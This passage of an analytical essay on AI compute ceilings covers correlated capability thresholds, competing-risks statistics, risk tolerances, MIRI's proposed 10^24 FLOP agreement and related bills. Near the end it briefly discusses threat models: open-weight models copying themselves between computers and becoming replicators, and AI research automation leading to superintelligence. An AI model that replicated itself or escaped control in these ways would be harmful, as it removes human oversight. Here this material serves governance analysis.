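The correlation also makes the failed biology test more surprising, since the moved curve had a third of its probability below 25. If testers miss a fifth of real crossings, the chance that the model has already reached the biology threshold unnoticed is 4% with independent thresholds and 9% with a correlation of 0.7. A clear crossing in one domain is therefore a reason to repeat the tests in the others.

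How much the analyst learns from a crossing depends on how early it came. If the cyber threshold had been at 27, with the biology threshold still ahead, the chance of crossing the biology threshold in the next half order of magnitude would be 58% under independence and 61% with the correlation. Both figures are high because little of the biology curve remains, and the correlation adds only three percentage points.

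### Why dependence lowers one risk and raises the other

Positive dependence between thresholds makes it less likely, before any crossing, that at least one is below a given ceiling, but after an early crossing it makes it more likely that the next one is close. The table shows both effects in the example.

| Correlation | Before any crossing: chance that at least one of the two is at or below 10^25 FLOP | After a cyber crossing at 10^25: chance that biology follows by 10^25.5 |
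|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 70% |

The two columns are consistent because dependence does not change the expected number of crossings below 10^25 FLOP. Each threshold has a 15.9% chance of being below that level, so the expected number is 0.32 at every correlation. But as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.7, the chance that both thresholds are below 10^25 rises from 2.5% to 8.4%, and the chance that at least one is falls by the same amount. When the thresholds are correlated, seeing one crossing therefore makes it more likely that the other threshold is also below 10^25.

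An analyst who used a high correlation to justify a higher ceiling must therefore accept a larger revision if a crossing comes early. The benchmark evidence makes a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable for today's thresholds, and in that range the revision is moderate, from 18% to between 22% and 30%.

When more thresholds are still ahead, the next crossing is closer, even if the thresholds are independent. If the cyber offence threshold is at 25 and three other capabilities with the same curve have yet to cross theirs, the chance that at least one follows within half an order of magnitude is 45% under independence and 65% if every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

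### What medical statistics says about the first event

Measuring the correlation would be better than assuming it, but first crossings alone are not enough to measure it. Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. A patient who could die of heart disease or cancer dies of only one, so the data include the age and cause of death but not when the other disease would have killed the same patient.

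Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that data on ages and causes of death can never rule out independent risks, because some set of independent lifetimes would always produce exactly the same record. A good fit to an independent model is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent. More patients would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the observed death rates.

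In Tsiatis's example, animals that could resist one disease for longer tended to die sooner of the other. If only the first disease existed, 37% of the animals would live past age 10 (in arbitrary units). For one strength of this dependence, a calculation that wrongly assumes independence gives 14%, even if it makes no other error.

An analyst of AI thresholds starts with an estimate of each separate curve, which Tsiatis did not assume anyone had. But according to *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013), first events do not determine the joint distribution even when the separate distributions are fully known. They can determine it if the statistician assumes a particular family of copulas, which are formulas that join separate distributions into one. The normal model with a shared efficiency factor is an assumption of the same kind, and an analyst cannot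 test it using first crossings.

Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that measured characteristics of the patients can make the dependence identifiable under certain conditions. The equivalent for AI would be many developers with different data and budgets, each approaching the thresholds separately. But only a few companies train the largest models, and they learn from one another's methods.

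### Why later crossings help only a little

After a model reaches the cyber threshold, developers can go on to reach the biology threshold, and the gap between the two is evidence about the dependence between them. In medical studies, a patient's death ends the record, so the times of other possible events are never observed. *Understanding competing risks*, a medical statistics paper, reports the criticism that there is something hypothetical about these unobserved times. The onset compute for biology is a real quantity that someone may later observe, although a crossing in AI research could lower it in the meantime.

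Suppose an analyst in the example gives equal odds to correlations of 0 and 0.7. If biology follows within half an order of magnitude, the odds become 41 to 18 in favor of 0.7, and its probability rises from 50% to 70%. If not, its probability falls to 42%. A ceiling that stopped progress after the first crossing would remove even this evidence and leave analysts in the same position as the medical statisticians.

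Even waiting for all four crossings would not settle whether the thresholds are correlated. The analyst could measure how far each onset compute was from its central estimate and calculate the spread of the four errors. A small spread suggests that one shared cause moved them all. If the thresholds are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the measured spread will be between 0.27 and 1.77 orders of magnitude in 95% of cases. With a correlation of 0.7, the range is 0.15 to 0.97, so a spread of 0.6 would be ordinary in either case.

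That calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on when each crossing happened. Choosing OpenAI's High level for cyber offence instead of Critical moves the crossing by about 0.9 orders of magnitude, more than the half order in the example. Companies also disagree at the severe end. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, but Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2, released in November, has not reached its own upper cyber tier, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. To reach that tier, a model must run whole operations alone, develop new attacks and adapt to stay in a network.

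A failure to reach a threshold can be as hard to interpret as a crossing. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its more severe biological level. In one exercise, no expert team using the model produced a report that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody knows what result would have changed it. Without a stated passing score, an analyst cannot tell whether the biology threshold is half an order of magnitude away or two.

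### A precaution is weaker evidence than a measurement

The example so far assumes that the analyst knows exactly where the cyber threshold is. A real declaration may be wrong, and even a correct one shows only that the threshold is at or below the compute of the model tested.

Suppose that a developer makes a declaration about a model at 10^25 FLOP, the correlation is 0.7, and the model has not reached the biology threshold. Before the declaration, the chance that the model had reached the cyber threshold was 9%. If the developer is as cautious as the company in the earlier biology example, with declaration rates of 95% and 50%, the chance rises to

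0.09 × 0.95 / (0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.50) = 16%

If the model has reached the cyber threshold, the chance that the biology threshold follows within half an order of magnitude of compute is 50%. If it has not, the chance is 14.7%. The probability that the model has reached the cyber threshold is 16%, so the overall chance for biology is 0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 14.7%, or 20%. If the developer waits for a convincing demonstration and makes false declarations in only 5% of cases, the probability that the model has reached the cyber threshold rises to 65% and the overall chance for biology rises to 38%.

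| What the analyst learns about cyber offence | Chance that biology follows by 10^25.5 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| A precautionary declaration at 10^25 | 20% |
| The threshold is at 10^25.5, just out of reach | 29% |
| A convincing demonstration at 10^25 | 38% |
| The threshold is exactly at 10^25 | 41% |
| The threshold is somewhere at or below 10^25 | 50% |

The last figure is the highest because it includes cases where the cyber threshold is far below 10^25, which would pull the biology curve down further.

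The precautionary row probably understates how much we can learn from a real precaution. A developer is more likely to say it cannot rule out a level when its model is close to that level, and a near miss is also informative, as the 29% in the table shows.

Astra illustrates both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out the Critical level was only a preliminary assessment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so an analyst should have moved the other curves only slightly. The September declaration justified a larger revision because it rested on test results. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, and that OpenAI had designed the test with the two unreported flaws so that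 the model could not have seen the answers in training.

### A threshold declared on expectation

Anthropic's declaration about AI research is harder to use because it rests on a forecast. In July, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be below the threshold and not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents from November. The system card for Mythos 5.2 states that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A financial filing dated the next day states that Anthropic has met it, based on what the company expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy applies when the company either observes or expects the required acceleration.

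For estimating onset compute, the declaration is closest to the near miss in the table, because it records an expected crossing rather than an actual one. It suggests that the threshold is a little above the compute used for the models Anthropic had already tested, but it sets no upper bound.

Some observers read the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own estimate was 1.88, and 32 of its 100 repeated fits gave at least 2.

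The threshold requires AI to have caused the doubling, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused two thirds of the extra speed, its contribution would raise the pace to 1.6 times the earlier rate rather than doubling it. Outsiders cannot determine whether AI caused the doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

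Placing this crossing on a compute scale is even harder because Anthropic does not disclose the training compute of its internal models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Probably, training methods and data are improving faster than before. This is direct evidence about the efficiency that all the thresholds share, so it should lower the other curves even if Anthropic's declaration turns out to be premature.

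Faster progress also shortens the wait for the next crossing. If the earlier pace was equivalent to 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute a year, and benchmark scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a 1.9-fold acceleration raises the pace to about 2.8 orders of magnitude a year. A threshold half an order of magnitude away would then be about two months off instead of four.

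## Setting one ceiling from the distribution of the first crossing

To set a ceiling from the curve for the first crossing, a regulator also needs a risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a crossing at or below the ceiling that the regulator will accept. The ceiling is then the highest c at which P(M ≤ c) does not exceed the tolerance. A lower ceiling would ban useful models unnecessarily.

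### Four equal thresholds and a 5% tolerance

In the earlier example, four capabilities have identical normal curves, each with a median of 10^26 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If only one of them mattered, the ceiling would be where F(c) is 5%, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the median, or 10^24.36 FLOP.

If all four capabilities matter and their thresholds are independent, each threshold can have a probability of at most 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or 1.27%, of falling below the ceiling. The ceiling then has to be 2.234 standard deviations below the median, at 10^23.77 FLOP. This is lower than the ceiling for one capability by a factor of 10^(2.234 − 1.645), or about 4. If the thresholds have a correlation of 0.7, each probability can be 1.9%, and the ceiling is lower than for one capability by a factor of 2.7.

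| Standard deviation of each curve | Ceiling for one capability | Four, correlation 0.7 | Four, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 10^25.18 | 10^24.96 | 10^24.88 |
| 1 order | 10^24.36 | 10^23.92 | 10^23.77 |
| 2 orders | 10^22.71 | 10^21.83 | 10^21.53 |

With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the joint ceiling is about 15 times lower than the ceiling for one capability if the thresholds are independent, and 7.5 times lower if their correlation is 0.7. The tolerance determines how many standard deviations each ceiling must be below the median, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the gap between the two ceilings on the log scale and squares the ratio between them.

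Uncertainty about each threshold can affect the ceiling more than the number of thresholds does. If each threshold has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, going from four independent capabilities to eight lowers the ceiling by a factor of 1.8. Keeping four capabilities but doubling the standard deviation lowers it by a factor of about 170.

Dependence between the thresholds matters less than either. An analyst who assumes nothing about it can allow each of the four capabilities a 1.25% risk, because the combined risk can't exceed the sum, 5%. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the resulting ceiling is less than 2% below the one for independent thresholds.

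Better evidence could allow a higher ceiling. Under the illustrative April 2026 curves for High cyber capability and for helping novices in biology, a 5% tolerance gives a ceiling of 10^24.42 FLOP if the two are independent, and biology accounts for almost all of the risk. If research cut the standard deviation of the biology curve from 1.2 to 0.8 without moving its median, the ceiling could rise to 10^24.94 FLOP, more than three times as much compute.

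### What the tolerance applies to

People usually state an acceptable risk of a catastrophe, not of a crossing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. A constant 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

Converting a tolerance for catastrophe into a tolerance for crossings requires an estimate of how often a crossing leads to catastrophe. If one in five does, a 1% tolerance for catastrophe corresponds to a 5% tolerance for crossings. In the example with four independent capabilities and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, tightening the tolerance for crossings from 10% to 1% lowers the ceiling by a factor of about seven.

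The ceiling also has to remain safe until the next revision. Onset compute falls over time, so the regulator should use the curves for the date of that revision. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a ceiling that will stay in place for two years has to be 36 times lower than one meant only for today, before allowing for uncertainty about the rate.

### Weighing each crossing by its harm

The rule treats every crossing as equally unacceptable. A regulator could instead multiply the probability of each crossing by the harm it would do, add the results, and compare the total with the benefits of allowing larger models.

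The two rules can lead to different ceilings. In the invented example below, a milder danger would cause 1 unit of harm. A severe danger is less likely, and the last three columns show the expected harm if it caused 10, 100 or 1,000 units.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Milder danger | Severe danger | At least one, if independent | Expected harm, severe = 10 | Severe = 100 | Severe = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
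| 10^23 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| 10^24 | 3% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| 10^25 | 15% | 1% | 15.9% | 0.25 | 1.15 | 10.15 |

With a 5% tolerance for any crossing, the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP regardless of the severities. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the ceiling brings 0.3 units of benefit. If the severe danger does 10 units of harm, raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 adds only 0.21 units of expected harm, so the loss-weighted rule gives 10^25. At 100 units of harm, it gives 10^24, the same as the minimum rule. At 1,000 units, even raising the ceiling from 10^23 to 10^24 adds more expected harm than benefit, so the loss-weighted rule gives 10^23.

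The case for weighting by harm is that under the minimum rule, a mild danger can largely determine the ceiling. Nearly all of the 15.9% risk at 10^25 FLOP comes from the milder danger, and adding more mild dangers to the list would lower the ceiling further. Weighting also makes dependence between the thresholds irrelevant, since expected harms add up whatever the correlation. This no longer holds if two crossings together would do more harm than the sum of their separate harms.

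The main reply is that severities are also uncertain, often more so than the probabilities. The amounts of harm in OpenAI's definition of severe harm and Clymer and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe differ by a factor of about 10,000, a wider range than the whole table covers. Averaging over this uncertainty makes the result depend mostly on the worst case. If severities of 10, 100 and 1,000 units are equally likely, the average is 370 and the rule gives a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, whereas using the middle estimate would give 10^24.

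The harm from crossing one threshold may also extend beyond that capability. Automated AI research would lower the other thresholds, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied its weights. Both are good reasons to treat a first crossing as a serious loss even if its direct harm seems moderate.

But the minimum rule still makes a judgment about severity, because it implicitly treats every danger on the list as equally harmful. A reasonable compromise is to set a separate tolerance for each class of severity and use the lowest ceiling that results. With a 20% tolerance for the milder danger and 0.1% for the severe one, the ceiling in the example is 10^24 FLOP. The regulator then only has to sort dangers into classes, which is easier than estimating the harm from each one.

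### MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's draft agreement between the United States, China and as many other countries as will join. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could keep training existing models, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP per run. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps all three limits.

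MIRI says that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit partly to avoid affecting hobbyists. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities.

The proposal mainly targets superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect that humanity could probably survive large cyberattacks or new biological weapons, terrible as those might be. They therefore rank dangers by severity, as the loss-weighted rule does, rather than looking for the earliest of several crossings. But they also want to stop before a model can automate AI research, because that could quickly lead to superintelligence.

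MIRI says nobody knows how high a ceiling would be too high, and calls its choice a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares setting the ceiling to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. MIRI set the ceiling well below the compute used to train today's best models, partly because it expected one or two more years of progress before any agreement took effect.

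These reasons support caution, but they don't derive the ceiling from a probability distribution and a tolerance. The safety margin can still be estimated. Grok 4 used about 10^26.7 FLOP in 2025 and did not produce a superintelligence. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer would need about 3.5 years to match Grok 4 with 10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's own estimate of 60-fold, it would take about 1.5 years. A superintelligence would presumably need considerably more compute than Grok 4, so the real margin is probably longer, but it shrinks quickly if research continues. The agreement's limits on research are therefore as important as the ceiling.

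The agreement also allows its technical body to change the limits. The body's director can lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore restore the higher ceiling by withholding approval. An automatic yearly reduction that stopped only if both countries voted to end it would be safer, since disagreement would leave the lower ceiling in place.

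### Which of the four thresholds it can still protect

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would come too late to prevent the first crossing of OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offence, and the agreement allows people to keep using existing models, including Astra. The ceiling could still limit the spread of that capability. OpenAI can restrict who uses Astra's cyber capabilities, but open-weight developers have recently followed the leading closed models by only four to seven months. Under the ceiling, they could not legally train a model to match Astra unless 10^24 FLOP became enough to do so.

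The milder levels are harder to protect for long. The table's figures come from shifting the illustrative April 2026 curves at the sixfold rate, without widening them, and treating the two thresholds as independent.

| Date | High cyber level at or below 10^24 FLOP | Novice biology level | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.1% | 6% | 6% |
| December 2027 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| December 2028 | 75% | 39% | 85% |

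These figures are no more reliable than the invented curves, but they show how soon a ceiling that looks cautious today could become too high for the milder levels. If the agreement took effect early and its research limits worked, the later rows would be too pessimistic.

For biology, the ceiling could still keep new general-purpose models from reaching the more severe level, which no developer has declared crossed. The allowance for existing models may be a gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so 10^23 FLOP is enough to train it further on about 340 billion tokens, nearly half the number of unique tokens ESM3 was trained on. Inspectors would have to approve that run, but a run on 34 billion tokens would stay just below the monitoring limit, so a developer could add a good deal of specialized biological data without seeking approval.

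Existing open-weight models can already copy themselves between prepared computers, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are public. The limit on further training would slow attempts to turn these models into full replicators, but better agent software might do so without any training. Monitoring large chip clusters would help find a replicator in a data centre, though not one spread across household devices.

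Automated AI research is the most important of the four for MIRI's purpose. A ceiling could keep developers from training a model that is better at AI research than any that exists now. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training, and that a model already able to automate much of AI development would require controls on how people run it. Anthropic's November declaration, which is partly a forecast, suggests that such a model may be close. MIRI adds that limits on research would be harder to verify if these models became widespread.

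The agreement can therefore still protect against superintelligence and the more severe level of biological capability, and it may protect against sustained replication. It would offer less protection against dangers that existing models already pose.

### The benefits it would give up

The strongest practical objection to such a low ceiling is that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

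MIRI agrees that setting the ceiling too low would sacrifice a lot of value. But its proposed agreement would leave today's models in use and could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. It would also permit research on narrow applications such as scientific discovery. China would be one of the agreement's two leading members, which partly addresses the worry about authoritarian states, as long as inspectors can detect secret projects.

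The ceiling is also less restrictive than it sounds, because with today's methods 10^24 FLOP should produce a much better model than GPT-4, if the measured efficiency gains hold at that scale. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of the compute used to train it.

The loss is smaller for these reasons, but it remains. Many of the benefits people hope for come from general models that work across fields, and an exception for medical software would not make up for losing those benefits. If larger models would have found treatments sooner, some patients would die during the delay.

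MIRI's more fundamental reply is that setting the ceiling too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. Governments can raise a ceiling that proves too low, but one that is too high could lead to human extinction, which nobody can undo. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that industries such as nuclear power guard against risks hundreds of times less likely than that.

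This is a good argument for some limit, but it does not establish that the limit should be 10^24 FLOP. The 10% figure refers to the danger from future AI as a whole. Choosing between 10^24 and 10^25 requires an estimate of how much risk the higher limit would add, which MIRI says nobody can give. Someone who thinks the added risk is tiny could accept everything MIRI says about extinction and still prefer the higher limit. MIRI can reply that, under so much uncertainty, confidence that the added risk is tiny is hard to justify.

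### One ceiling or several limits

A single ceiling has to be low enough for the most restrictive threshold, even if a less burdensome control could deal with that danger. How much such a control would raise the ceiling depends on the curves. In the example with four equal, independent capabilities, removing one raises the ceiling by a factor of only 1.3. With the illustrative curves for cyber offence and biology, fully controlling the biology danger by other means would raise the ceiling fivefold, from 10^24.42 to 10^25.14 FLOP.

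Even if limits on access to dangerous data and materials prevented only half of the crossings in biology, the ceiling could rise to 10^24.78, or 2.3 times as much compute. Dangers with a wide curve are therefore the best candidates for separate controls. For biology, this strengthens the case for data controls and a lower limit for specialized models, neither of which a general ceiling can replace.

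For automated AI research, a control on how developers use models may work better than a limit on their training. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. At the combined rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, this would keep the models doing research about 1.1 orders of magnitude behind the frontier. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's outline for legislation, published at the end of November, includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. At the same rate, the lag would be 0.25 to 0.37 orders of magnitude. Either rule would slow the feedback from better models to better research, but neither would prevent models from eventually reaching a dangerous level.

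Lifland and colleagues also propose requiring companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside users and 25% for safety research that they publish. This would limit how many spare chips a company under a training ceiling could use to run research agents.

Another approach is to limit capability directly. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that could rise as safeguards improve. The proposal would measure models partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike a compute ceiling, this limit would not have to fall each year to keep pace with efficiency, because better training methods show up in the measurement. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, so it could miss a dangerous skill in one narrow field, and it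 is as hard to relate to real-world danger as compute is. Developers would also have to measure it during training to stop a run in time.

A bill introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a compute limit with bans on capabilities. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, it would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold officials would adjust every year. It would also ban several abilities at any scale, including substantially accelerating AI research, breaking into protected infrastructure and helping people make biological weapons. Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the pause would last until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a review process, while the ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

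The bill's compute limit is 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit of 10^24. With the curves shifted to December 2026, the chance that at least one of the two milder levels can be reached is about 42% at the bill's limit, compared with 6% at MIRI's. The bill therefore relies heavily on its capability bans, which regulators can enforce only after someone has trained and tested a model. But it treats existing large models more strictly than MIRI's agreement does, because it would forbid almost all further training of them during the pause. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in November, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January.

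A regulator that sets several limits must still keep the total risk within its tolerance. The simplest way is to divide the tolerance among the dangers. If the tolerance is 5%, the regulator might allow 2% for biology and 1% each for cyber offence, replication and AI research. The combined chance then cannot exceed 5%, however the thresholds depend on one another. Each limit can be as high as its share permits, and officials can revise one without recalculating the rest.

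Several limits, however, create more boundaries to exploit and more evidence to check. A compute ceiling mainly requires counting chips and operations, whereas Lifland and colleagues admit that a direct limit on risk would depend on subjective assessments and be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A general ceiling also offers some protection against dangers nobody has thought to list, which domain-specific limits cannot do. It is therefore worth keeping even if separate controls deal with every known danger, although those controls may allow it to be higher.
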